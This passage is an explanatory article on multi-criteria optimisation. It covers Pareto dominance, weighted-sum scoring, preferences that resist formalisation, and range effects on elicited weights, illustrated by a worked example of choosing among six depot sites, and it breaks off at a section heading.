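# Preferences that resist formalisation: Pareto frontiers and weight sensitivity in optimisation

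## What are weights, scores and Pareto frontiers?

An optimiser is a procedure, almost always a computer program, that searches a set of options for the one with the highest value of some number. Someone has to define that number, which is easy for a courier who wants the shortest route, because only distance matters and a map measures it. Siting a road or dividing a hospital budget is harder because several things matter at once, more of one usually means less of another, and nobody can give the optimiser data or a formula for some of them. Multi-criteria optimisation is the branch of operations research that deals with conflicting measures. It overlaps with decision analysis, the study of how people can structure difficult choices.

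When people disagree about priorities, analysts often postpone the question. They discard every option that another option matches or beats on all measures, work out how the best remaining option depends on the priorities, and leave the choice to people. The terms involved are often used loosely, especially "weight", so this section explains them with a small example.

### Six sites for a depot

Suppose a town needs a new depot and has six possible sites. It compares them on two criteria, which are measured ways in which options differ. One is how much money a site saves, and the other is how quiet it leaves the neighbourhood. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

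| Site | Cost saving | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 60 |
| D | 30 | 90 |
| E | 0 | 100 |
| F | 70 | 45 |

Building at Site F would also spare a market square that residents value. Nobody has scored the square, so it appears in neither column.

*Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British government manual for officials who have to compare options in this way, calls such a table a performance matrix. The matrix has a row for each option and a column for each criterion, and the manual's example compares seven toasters. In the simplest kind of appraisal, the matrix is the end product, and the decision makers judge the options by looking at it. This can be quick and effective, but *Multi-criteria analysis* warns that it also lets in unjustified assumptions, and so produces wrong rankings.

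The town's raw data would be pounds and decibels. More recent British guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in May 2024, gives the usual conversion. The best option on a criterion gets 100, the worst gets 0, and the rest fall in between on a straight line. For a raw measurement $x$ the points are

$$100 \times \frac{x - x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{worst}}}.$$

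The formula also works for decibels, where lower is better, because the signs cancel. The straight line is a simplification. A fuller analysis would use a curve if, say, the first reductions in noise mattered more to people than later ones.

### Dominance and the frontier

Some comparisons need no priorities at all. B saves more than F (80 against 70) and is quieter (50 against 45), so on these two criteria nobody has a reason to prefer F. B dominates F. In general, write $f_i(x)$ for the points that option $x$ gets on criterion $i$. Then $x$ dominates $y$ when

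$$f_i(x) \ge f_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(x) > f_j(y) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

*Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (Hartikainen and Ojalehto, 2018) gives the same definition with the inequalities reversed, because it minimises its criteria, as engineering papers often do. The choice of direction makes no substantive difference.

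The Pareto frontier (or Pareto front), named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of options that no other option dominates. With six sites, we can find it by hand. A alone has the highest saving and E alone has the highest quietness, so nothing dominates either. To dominate B, a site would have to save at least 80, but only A does, and it has no quietness at all. To dominate D, a site would need a quietness of at least 90, but only E has that, and it saves nothing. Nothing dominates C either, because the sites that save at least as much (A, B and F) are all noisier, and the sites that are at least as quiet (D and E) save less. So the frontier is A, B, C, D and E.

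Dominance cannot rank B against D, or any other pair on the frontier. Roy, So and Ma (2023) point out in *Optimization on Pareto sets* that such problems have no canonical total ordering of their solutions, meaning that the problem itself does not supply a ranking from best to worst. Frommann (2026) notes in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* that the frontier does not determine which design to build, so an engineer who has to choose one needs a score or some equivalent statement of preference.

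Dominance also depends on which criteria and options are in the table. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, show this with four cars. For a buyer who cares about price and top speed, a BMW at 50,000 euros and 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln stretch limousine at 60,000 euros and 130 km/h. If the buyer also wants a big car, the Lincoln joins the frontier because, at eight metres, it is the longest of the four. It also joins if the buyer keeps the original two criteria but refuses a silver car, which rules out the BMW. *Multi-criteria analysis* accordingly advises officials who find a dominated option to ask whether it has some advantage that the criteria miss, as site F plainly does.

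### Turning two criteria into one score

A score is a single number computed from the criteria, and an optimiser can maximise it. Any rule that produces one is a scalarisation. The most common rule is the weighted sum:

$$S(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_n f_n(x), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1.$$

With two criteria one weight is enough. Write $w$ for the weight on saving, which leaves $1-w$ for quietness:

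$$S = w \times \text{saving} + (1-w) \times \text{quietness}.$$

Scaling the weights so they add up to 1 doesn't change the ranking, because only their proportions matter. Weights of 3 and 1 rank the sites exactly as 0.75 and 0.25 do. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) uses this fact to normalise the weights in the general case.

The weight $w$ sets an exchange rate between quietness and saving, not the importance of saving in itself. One point of quietness counts for as much as $(1-w)/w$ points of saving. At $w = 0.5$ the rate is one for one, and at $w = 0.8$ a point of quietness is worth only a quarter of a point of saving. The size of a point depends on the scale. Suppose the cheapest site saves the town £1 million a year more than the most expensive. Then a point of saving is £10,000 a year, and equal weights value a point of quietness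 at £10,000 a year too. If the gap were £4 million, equal weights would value it at £40,000 a year, even though nobody's feelings about noise had changed.

A weight means very little without its scale. *Multi-criteria analysis* defines a weight as the value of moving from the bottom of one scale to the top, relative to the same move on another. The 2024 guidance says not to derive weights from importance alone. In its example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly separates the options. Analysts call weights set this way swing weights, after the swing from worst to best.

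Here are the six sites at $w = 0.5$.

| Site | 0.5 × saving | 0.5 × quietness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| D | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| E | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| F | 35 | 22.5 | 57.5 |

B wins and D comes second. F, the dominated site, comes third, ahead of three sites on the frontier. A dominated option can place well in a weighted sum, but it can't come first if every weight is positive, because the option that dominates it always gets a higher total. Emmerich and Deutz use the same argument to show that a weighted sum with positive weights always picks a point on the frontier. For the depot, B leads F by $10w + 5(1-w)$ points, which is never less than 5.

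The weighted sum is only one scalarisation, and others can rank the same table differently even with the same weights. Frommann compares it with three alternatives. One of them, a version of the weighted Tchebycheff method, scores an option mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, so lower is better. If the ideal is 100 on both criteria and the weights stay equal at 0.5, B falls short by 20 on saving and 50 on quietness, so it scores 25. C falls short by 50 and 40, so it also scores 25. F scores 27.5, D scores 35, and A and E score 50. C was fourth under the weighted sum and now ties with B for first, although Frommann's version includes a small extra term that breaks ties and would favour B here.

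### What the equal weights settled

Choosing a weight of 0.5 favours some residents' preferences over others', though the analyst may well think of it as neutral. B beats D only if 50 points of saving are worth more than 40 points of quietness. Any resident who would give up more than 1.25 points of saving for a point of quietness would prefer D, but B is ranked higher without anyone having asked residents what trade they would accept.

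A and E, the noisiest and quietest sites, tie because the weighted sum is fully compensatory, meaning that enough of one criterion makes up for any lack of another. The town may accept this, but some residents might consider a quietness of 0 unacceptable however well the site does on other criteria, and no choice of $w$ expresses that view. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests that most public decisions allow such trade-offs but acknowledges that some do not, perhaps where ethical issues are central.

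In the sum, a step from 0 to 10 on quietness also counts as much as a step from 90 to 100, and it counts the same at a cheap site as at an expensive one. According to the manual, the second of these assumptions is called mutual independence of preferences, and analysts should check it before adding up the scores. The market square doesn't affect the total, because leaving a criterion out of a weighted sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

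Choosing by instinct also involves weights. According to the manual, nearly all decisions imply some weighting, though it may be implicit and inconsistent. A councillor who chooses D simply because they like it has still accepted a rate of exchange between money and noise. The formula at least makes that rate explicit, so anyone who is able to see the formula can object to it.

### Before, after or during the search

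People's preferences have to enter at some point, and the literature classifies methods by when they do. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) distinguishes three possibilities.

With an a priori method, the decision maker states preferences before the search. The council fixes $w = 0.5$, the computer returns B, and no one has to consider the other five sites. This takes little computation and gives a clear answer, but *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) describes these methods as assuming that the decision maker's complete preferences over the objectives are available before the optimisation starts. *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014) says they require an accurate utility function (a formula for the overall value of any combination of results)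 and a complete list of objectives, and it treats this as a drawback in many practical situations. Hartikainen and Ojalehto add that people may find it hard to define their preferences without having seen a feasible solution. A councillor might not know how many points of saving a point of quietness is worth, but still know at once whether to vote for B or D when shown both.

With an a posteriori method, the computer first produces the frontier, or a representative sample of it, and people then choose from that. The council would get A to E, and no one would have to state a weight. This is easy with five sites, but with thousands of designs and six or seven criteria, computing the frontier can take a long time and choosing from it can be even harder. Roy and colleagues expect the approach to become less viable, or to need more interaction, as the number of objectives grows. One remedy is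 to prune the frontier to a small representative subset, which the 2025 paper counts as a separate approach.

An interactive method alternates between the two. The computer shows a solution, the decision maker reacts, and the computer searches again. Hartikainen and Ojalehto used this approach with a real decision maker on the design of a wastewater treatment plant with five criteria: nitrogen left in the water, power for aeration, chemicals, surplus sludge and biogas. In each round he could choose to improve a criterion as far as possible, improve it to a stated level, keep it unchanged, let it worsen to a stated limit, or leave it free for that round. He never had to give a weight. In an earlier study of the same plant, though, one simulation took about 11 seconds and the analysis ran 200 of them, so each round lasted over half an hour. The new work aimed to replace the simulator with a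 fast approximation of the frontier while he explored.

For the depot, the choice between these methods matters most for site F. Postponing the weights doesn't add missing criteria, so a council that receives this table's frontier gets five sites, excluding F. In the interactive methods that Emmerich and Deutz describe, feedback can revise the objectives and constraints as well as their priorities. A councillor who knows the market square could therefore bring it up during the search, if she thinks of it.

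## Why can some preferences not be written down in advance?

With an a priori method, an analyst has to ask the council for $w$, the weight on saving, before the search begins. The council may not supply it, for several different reasons. A councillor may have no preference until she sees the sites, or have one that she can apply but not describe. She may know her weight but not want to publish it. She may find that neither of two sites is better, whatever she learns about them. Or the weight may have to come from a whole council whose members disagree. In each case the preference is non-formalisable, meaning that its holder cannot supply it in advance as data, a formula or code.

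### Preferences that form during the choice

Asking someone for $w$ assumes that they already have one. Psychologists who study choice often doubt this, and speak of constructed preferences, which people form when they face a choice. A councillor who has never had to compare noise with money may have no exchange rate between them in mind. She will form one when she looks at B and D, and might have formed a different one if the analyst had shown her A and E first.

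Interactive methods allow for preferences that cannot be written down in advance. Hartikainen and Ojalehto treat any preference information from a decision maker as "only partial and perhaps flawed", and expect the decision maker to learn about the problem while exploring the frontier. The philosopher Elijah Millgram goes further, arguing that people who deliberate about their ends build a conception of what matters out of desires, preferences and reflexes (reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, 2007). He compares such a person to a painter whose picture is not a copy of any existing image, but who is still guided by experience and can still get things wrong. If he is right, a councillor can form her preference well or badly, even though she had nothing to write down beforehand.

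### Preferences that people can use but not state

Other preferences are settled but tacit. Chang (2002) gives an everyday example in *The Possibility of Parity*, though she uses it for another purpose. Someone tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea. The taster is the authority on which tastes better to her, and she doesn't need a formula that trades pungency against fragrance. Similarly, the wastewater expert who worked with Hartikainen and Ojalehto could say which criterion to improve next without ever giving a weight.

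Whole communities can have preferences like this. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, says that people develop and pass on their sense of what is good through stories, legends, music and ritual. A town could have learned to value its market square this way, but an optimiser cannot use such stories as input.

In principle, the analyst can tell a tacit preference from a constructed one by asking the same questions again in a different order. If the councillor had the preference all along, her answers should stay the same. In practice this is hard to judge, because people also change their answers by mistake.

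### Preferences that are costly to declare

A councillor may know her weight but keep it to herself. If a point of saving is worth £10,000 a year and she writes down $w = 0.5$, she tells the depot's future neighbours that a point of their quiet is worth £10,000 a year to her, and her opponents can quote that figure. Voting for B over D reveals only that her $w$ is above $4/9$, the weight at which the two sites tie.

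An argument by Joseph Raz helps explain why naming a rate can do damage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, he imagines someone offering you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more, since then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on the social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a problem for a theory of value, but a politician's reputation also depends on conventions.

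Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat certain goods this way. Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas asked people to choose between money, ordinary goods and "noncommodities" such as friendship. Participants tended to choose the noncommodities, and found choosing between those and money easiest. Beattie and Barlas took this to mean that people were following a rule rather than calculating a trade-off. A councillor whose voters follow such a rule about peace and quiet has a good reason not to publish a weight for it. She might still reveal one in a secret ballot, but Raz's spouse could not, because he has none.

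### Groups whose members disagree

Suppose three councillors put weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 on saving. The average weight is 0.5, at which B wins. But two of the councillors have weights below $4/9$ and prefer D to B, so D would beat B in a vote. Every councillor has stated a complete preference, yet the council has no weight of its own until it decides how to combine theirs. Neither method is neutral, because averaging favours the councillor with the extreme view and voting ignores how strongly anyone feels.

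Some philosophers see a parallel between a divided group and a single person torn between values. Fred D'Agostino has applied methods of social choice, the theory of how groups combine preferences, to the conflicts of individuals. Richard Pildes and Elizabeth Anderson warn against relying on the parallel too heavily, because it assumes that the group's members already have well-ordered preferences. They argue that people need to take part in democratic institutions to form them. If so, collecting weights from the three councillors before they have debated the depot could be premature.

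### The small-improvement argument

A single person may also be unable to rank two options, even after thinking hard about both. The best-known argument that this need not be ignorance or indifference is the small-improvement argument. Versions of it are old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis. Chang illustrates it with a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher:

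1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good either. If they were, anything better than the first would be better than the second.

Suppose a councillor cannot choose between B and D, and still cannot choose after B's saving rises from 80 to 81. If B and D had tied in her score, the extra point would have put B ahead. She was therefore not indifferent between them, and no weighted sum with a single fixed weight $w$ describes her preferences.

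Chang uses the coffee and the tea to answer the objection that the person choosing might just not know which option is better. You could judge that neither drink tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you would be missing.

She also has a version that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. Suppose the salary of one of two very different careers rises a dollar at a time, from a level where that career is clearly worse than the other to a level where it is clearly better. If, as seems plausible, a single dollar cannot turn the worse career into the better one, then at some salary in between it is neither better nor worse. The careers are not exactly equal at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make the first career worse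 and fifty cents more would make it better, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

Chang thinks that some pairs like these careers, which many philosophers would call incomparable, can be compared. Suppose Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse in one respect than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is obviously better than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang doubts that one small change in one respect could make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Working back up the series, she infers that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Since they are not related as better, worse or equal, she concludes that there must be a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

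### Broome's reply

John Broome thinks these cases show only that "better" is a vague word. His example in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. If the option of staying is held fixed while the journey varies, leaving is definitely better when the journey is safe and definitely worse when it is nearly hopeless. In between, Broome says, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that leaving is better, just as a colour can be on the borderline of being redder than a certain orange. On this account, the first step of the small-improvement argument is borderline rather than true. An extra $1,000 doesn't seem to decide the choice because it moves the case only a short way across a wide borderline.

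In a later chapter Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she argues against vagueness separately, by comparing how people may settle the two kinds of case. Suppose someone has to sort Herbert, who is borderline bald, into a "bald" or a "not bald" pile. He can flip a coin, and if a friend sorts Herbert the other way, they have no real disagreement. But people can't settle the comparison between Mozart and Michelangelo with a coin flip. Mozart might come out ahead on one weighting of the relevant qualities and behind on another, and people can still argue about which weighting they ought to adopt. If Chang is right, an analyst who cannot get a weight from the council may not just pick 0.5 and treat the question as settled.

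Broome's own case used to rely on a "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers to take his holidays in large countries, but otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is borderline, so the principle implies that France is definitely a better destination for him than Ireland. But that could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome now concedes that the principle has exceptions.

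He puts more weight on gradation. As the journey to Britain gets safer, the case for leaving should get stronger all the way through the middle zone. Vagueness explains this easily, because "leaving is better" is true on more and more ways of making "better" precise. If it were definitely false throughout the zone that either option is better, we would need a further theory to explain why the case gets stronger.

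The dispute is still open. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends Broome's conclusion without the collapsing principle. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, builds a formal model that allows both vagueness and genuine incommensurability.

### A preference as unanimity among utility functions

A preference with gaps is easier to handle mathematically than this dispute might suggest. In standard expected utility theory, a person ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If the ranking obeys certain axioms, a single utility function represents it, so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. One of these axioms, completeness, requires the person to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. In 1962, Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility theory without this axiom.

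Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, gave a precise answer. They keep the other axioms. Transitivity requires that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$ and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. Continuity rules out rankings that suddenly reverse in the limit. The set of outcomes must also be a compact metric space, which any finite list of outcomes satisfies. There is then a set $U$ of utility functions such that

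$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in U,$$

where $p \succsim q$ means that $p$ is at least as good as $q$. The person behaves like a committee that ranks one lottery above another only when its members are unanimous. Wherever they disagree, the preference has a gap. The set $U$ is unique in a well-defined sense, though not literally. Adding the average of two functions already in $U$, for instance, changes nothing, because the average agrees whenever both of them do.

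The remaining axioms are not trivial. Experiments have found many people violating the axioms of expected utility, and continuity excludes anyone for whom the smallest amount of one value outranks any amount of another. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* finds that a standard continuity axiom of Herstein and Milnor is enough for such a result when the space of options has countable dimension, but not when the dimension is uncountable. A town with six sites has a finite-dimensional space of options, so the axiom is enough there.

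The theorem doesn't require every function in $U$ to be a weighted sum of saving and quietness. If they all are, they differ only in $w$, so $U$ becomes a set of admissible weights $W$. One site is then at least as good as another when its score is at least as high for every $w$ in $W$.

A councillor might find any weight $w$ from 0.3 to 0.6 acceptable. The gap between two sites' scores changes linearly with $w$, so comparing the sites at 0.3 and 0.6 is enough to show whether one scores higher across the whole range.

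| Site | Score at $w = 0.3$ | Score at $w = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 |
| B | 59 | 68 |
| C | 57 | 54 |
| D | 72 | 54 |
| E | 70 | 40 |
| F | 52.5 | 60 |

At both ends, B beats A, C and F, and D beats E. B and D each win at one end, so both remain and she has no preference between them. If she ruled out no weights, the ends would be 0 and 1, and she would compare the sites on quietness alone and then on saving alone, which is the test for Pareto dominance. The frontier is therefore the set of sites that no other site beats at every weight when all weights are admissible, and narrowing $W$ can shrink that set.

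*Reasoning with Sorted-Pareto Dominance and other Qualitative and Partially Ordered Preferences* (O'Mahony, 2013) also works with several orderings at once, and distinguishes options that are necessarily optimal, meaning optimal on every ordering, from those optimal on only some. For this councillor, B and D are each optimal for some weights, but no site is optimal for all of them. If she narrowed her range of weights to between 0.5 and 0.6, B would be necessarily optimal, even though she still couldn't rank D against F.

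Amartya Sen would let a person with gaps in her preferences choose any option that is not worse than another. Isaac Levi is stricter and allows only options that are best on at least one of the relevant considerations. The two rules give different results for site C. If every weight is admissible, no site outscores C under all of them, so Sen would permit it. But B outscores C whenever $w$ is above 0.25 and D outscores it whenever $w$ is below 0.6, so C never comes first, and Levi would reject it if the weights are the relevant considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Levi's rule is plausible for an option that is only slightly behind the winner each time. C is well behind, trailing B by 30 points on saving and D by 30 points on quietness. Even so, the case against C depends on using a weighted sum, since C tied with B for first under the Tchebycheff score.

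### The money pump

Critics argue that people with incomplete preferences can fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave them worse off. Suppose the town owns site B and has the same range of weights, 0.3 to 0.6. A trader offers to swap B for D. The town has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers a slightly worse version of B, with a saving of 78 instead of 80. The town cannot rank that against D either, so it may accept again. It would then have a worse site than the one it started with, and the trader could repeat the process.

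One response is that the danger is exaggerated. Broome once argued that there is no puzzle if people have changed their minds and rejected their earlier choice. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that the reasons for choosing a career also count against constantly changing careers, since success takes time. The same applies to depots. These replies explain why people seldom cycle through their options, but they don't identify a mistake in doing so.

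Chang suggests that when the reasons run out, people can commit themselves to an option, which gives them a new reason to stick with it. Broome objects that people may also drift into a choice without committing to anything, as Chang allows. Anders Herlitz argues that two-step accounts like hers still permit money pumps unless they include further formal conditions. Rabinowicz's solution is instead that a person may prefer either of two incommensurate options but may not have cyclic preferences. Broome asks why cycles are forbidden. If the reason is that they lead to money pumps, the solution assumes what it was supposed to explain.

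Broome thinks vagueness gives a better account, and the depot example shows how. B beats D if $w$ is above $4/9$, or about 0.444. D beats the worse version of B if $w$ is below $5/11$, or about 0.455. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so at every weight at least one of the two swaps was a mistake. The town therefore definitely made a mistake, although neither swap is definitely a mistake on its own.

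Elson has argued that a town that has already taken D must therefore refuse the worse version of B. Broome disagrees, and gives a case in which both versions of B are definitely better than D. A town that had foolishly taken D should then accept the worse version of B, because it would still be an improvement. So the earlier choice doesn't always bind the later one. A council that makes many similar decisions could protect itself by picking one admissible weight and using it every time, but it would have no basis in its preferences for choosing that weight over the others.

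### Can careful questioning fill the gaps?

Analysts who use multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis, are more optimistic. They think a missing weight usually means that the analyst hasn't finished asking questions. The analyst replaces one hard question with several easier ones. Suppose a site scores 0 on both criteria, and the councillor can raise either its quietness to 100 or its saving to $k$. The analyst varies $k$ until the councillor has no preference between the two. If that happens at 80, then $80w = 100(1-w)$, so $w$ is about 0.56. The analyst can then test this weight. It ranks B above D, and if the councillor disagrees, they go back over her answers until everything is consistent.

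Some philosophers would expect this to work. Donald Regan holds that if we specify any two things well enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. A defender of the theory can also say that people find a trade-off difficult when they have never thought about it before, and that this difficulty doesn't prove there is a gap in their preferences.

The questioning could fail for the reason given in the small-improvement argument. The councillor might be unable to choose when $k$ is 80, and still be unable to choose at 70 or 95. If she has no preference when $k$ is between 60 and 100, then since $w = 100/(100+k)$, her answers give a range of weights from 0.5 to 0.625. If the analyst pressed her for a single number, she would probably give one, but she may have made it up to end the interview. This problem is separate from the biases that particular ways of asking introduce.

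B has the highest score throughout that range, so the council could choose B without settling whether the range reflects a real gap or an unfinished interview. The distinction would matter if the range included $4/9$, where the ranking of B and D reverses.

### What a set of weights can represent

A set of weights best suits an incomplete preference, provided that a weighted sum is the right kind of score. We cannot tell from the set whether the gap in the preference comes from parity, vagueness or uncertainty, since all three could produce the same range of weights. Using a set of weights also assumes that the person accepts some rate of exchange, so it cannot describe the spouse in Raz's example, who accepts none.

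An analyst can also represent a divided council with a set of weights, one for each member. The analyst has to keep the individual weights, because a range from 0.3 to 0.8 doesn't show that two of the three councillors are near the bottom of it. The set also doesn't determine whether the councillors should vote or average their weights.

When a preference is tacit, the analyst can use the set of weights to record what the councillor's choices have revealed so far. If she picks D over B, her $w$ is below $4/9$, and further choices can narrow the range. But if she picks F over B because of the market square, no weight fits her choice, since B outscores F at every weight. The analyst then learns that the criteria leave out something she cares about.

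A councillor who wants to hide the exact weight she gives an objective can still take part by agreeing to a range that contains it. The range reflects what she is willing to say in public, but her preference is a single weight, so an analyst who takes a wide range to mean that she is undecided will misread her.

A set of weights cannot represent a constructed preference before the councillor has formed it. The analyst can start by allowing every weight from 0 to 1, but that range only reflects the lack of any answer. Once the councillor has compared some sites, the analyst can work out which weights fit her choices. Those weights describe a preference she formed by looking at particular sites in a particular order, and she may form a different one when the town needs its next depot.

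## How can a preference be stated without a complete formula?

A councillor who cannot give the analyst a complete formula can usually still give useful information, such as how she rates one improvement against another, which of them matters more, which of two sites she prefers, or what noise level she would refuse to accept. Each answer rules out some weights or some sites. Questions that are easier to answer usually rule out fewer sites.

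### Asking for an exact weight

In swing weighting, the councillor imagines a site that scores 0 on both criteria and picks one criterion to raise to 100. Suppose she picks quietness. The analyst gives that rise 100 points and asks her to rate the same rise in saving against it. If she gives saving 90 points, its weight $w$ is $90/190$, or about 0.47, and B wins. If she gives it 70, $w$ is about 0.41 and D wins. At 80, the two sites tie.

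The trade-off questions described earlier instead produce pairs of options that she finds equally good. Punkka (2012) explains in *Rank-based information in multiattribute decision and efficiency analysis* that each pair gives a linear equation. The analyst solves these equations for the ratios between the weights. With $n$ criteria, $n-1$ independent pairs are enough, and the analyst can use any further pair to check the earlier answers.

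Greco (2018), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Ordinal Regression and Robust Ordinal Regression*, gives the condition that the answers have to meet. Let $k_{ij}$ be the number of points on criterion $j$ that someone would give up for one more point on criterion $i$. Then

$$k_{ij} = \frac{w_i}{w_j}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k_{ij} = k_{il} \times k_{lj}.$$

Someone who would give up two points of saving for a point of quietness, and three points of quietness for a point of landscape, should give up six points of saving for a point of landscape. If she says four, she has to change at least one of her answers.

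Both methods produce a complete ranking of the sites, but the ranking is only as reliable as the numbers behind it. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes an internet experiment that compared five methods, including swing weighting and trade-off questions. The methods are based on the same theory, but they gave different weights because people limited their answers to the numbers each method suggested. The same habit could affect whether our councillor answers 70 or 90, and so whether D or B is chosen.

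### Why a weight depends on the range

Guidance for practitioners on Oppla, a European platform for nature-based solutions, calls "Which is more important, economy or environment?" a bad question because nobody can answer it without knowing how large the impacts are. Likewise, the family choosing between equally safe cars could not judge how much weight to give safety without knowing how much the cars differed in it.

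Suppose each pound saved is worth $a$ to the councillor and each decibel of noise avoided is worth $b$. If the best and worst sites differ by $R_s$ pounds and $R_q$ decibels, and value rises in a straight line, then her weight on saving is

$$w = \frac{a R_s}{a R_s + b R_q}.$$

Only $a$ and $b$ describe her values. The ranges depend on which sites are on the list, so her weight can change even if her values stay the same.

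Suppose the owner of site A withdraws it. A had both the highest saving and the lowest quietness, so the highest saving is now B's 80 and the lowest quietness is F's 45. If the analyst rescales both measures to run from 0 to 100 again and keeps the weights equal, the scores are as follows.

| Site | Rescaled saving | Rescaled quietness | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 9.1 | 54.5 |
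| C | 62.5 | 27.3 | 44.9 |
| D | 37.5 | 81.8 | 59.7 |
| E | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| F | 87.5 | 0 | 43.8 |

B used to beat D by 65 to 60, and now D beats B. Neither site has changed, and A was never close to winning. But equal weights now imply a different exchange rate between saving and quietness. If an original point of saving is worth £10,000 a year, equal weights used to value an original point of quietness at £10,000 a year too. They now value 55 original points of quietness at £800,000 a year, or about £14,500 each.

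To keep her old rate, the councillor has to multiply each weight by the fraction of the old range that remains (0.8 for saving and 0.55 for quietness), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Her weight on saving rises from 0.5 to 0.59, and B wins again by 63.0 to 55.6.

### Do people adjust for the range?

Experiments suggest that the councillor would change her answer too little if the analyst asked the swing question again with the smaller ranges, though in theory asking again should be enough.

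Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the attribute ranges and elicited weights by two methods, direct ratios and a regression procedure. People adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both methods, but the bias was smaller with the regression procedure. Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index that equals 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports their index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

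How the question is asked makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three methods in two experiments. Monat reports that the index was only 0.12 when people rated importance directly, but 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. After A withdraws, our councillor would have to make about 40% of the full correction to keep B in first place. Judging by Fischer's figure for swing weights, she would manage it, but judging by von Nitzsch and Weber's average, she might not. The comparison is rough, because their index doesn't measure quite the same percentage.

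One possible explanation is that people have their own range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) asked students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and found that the range of the alternatives had almost no effect on the weights. They concluded that people judge importance against a set of plausible alternatives, whatever alternatives they are shown. Monat suggests another reason, which is that changing a weight can feel like changing one's values. An engineer comparing bridge designs that are all very safe may not want to give safety a low weight.

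Monat's remedy is to let people set the ends of the scale from experience. The analyst asks what price would be terrible and what price excellent, then asks for ordinary importance weights. Monat tried this on 42 graduate students and staff, who compared three cars priced within $200 of each other. Almost everyone ranked the best car first, both with this method and with swing weights. But with swing weights, six of the 42 ranked a Cavalier above a Saturn that cost $100 more and was at least as good in every other respect, while nobody did so with the wider scales. When the two methods disagreed, the median swing weight on price was 0.33 for a range of only $200, slightly below the 0.36 that the same people gave to price in general.

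This evidence is weaker than it looks. Monat chose cases in which a heavily weighted criterion hardly varied, and decided in advance which ranking was right, although someone could sensibly prefer to save the $100. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than other weights. Monat replies that they never asked people to set the ends of that range themselves.

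Swing weights can be combined with these wider scales if the analyst asks about the swing between the ends of the wider scale, because the weight then matches the scale. Monat also questions this combination on the grounds that it corrects for the range twice, but it doesn't if the weights are set this way. The town could therefore fix both ends of each scale, in pounds or decibels, before listing any sites, and ask about swings between them. Adding or removing Site A would then not change any other site's score.

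### Splitting a criterion in two

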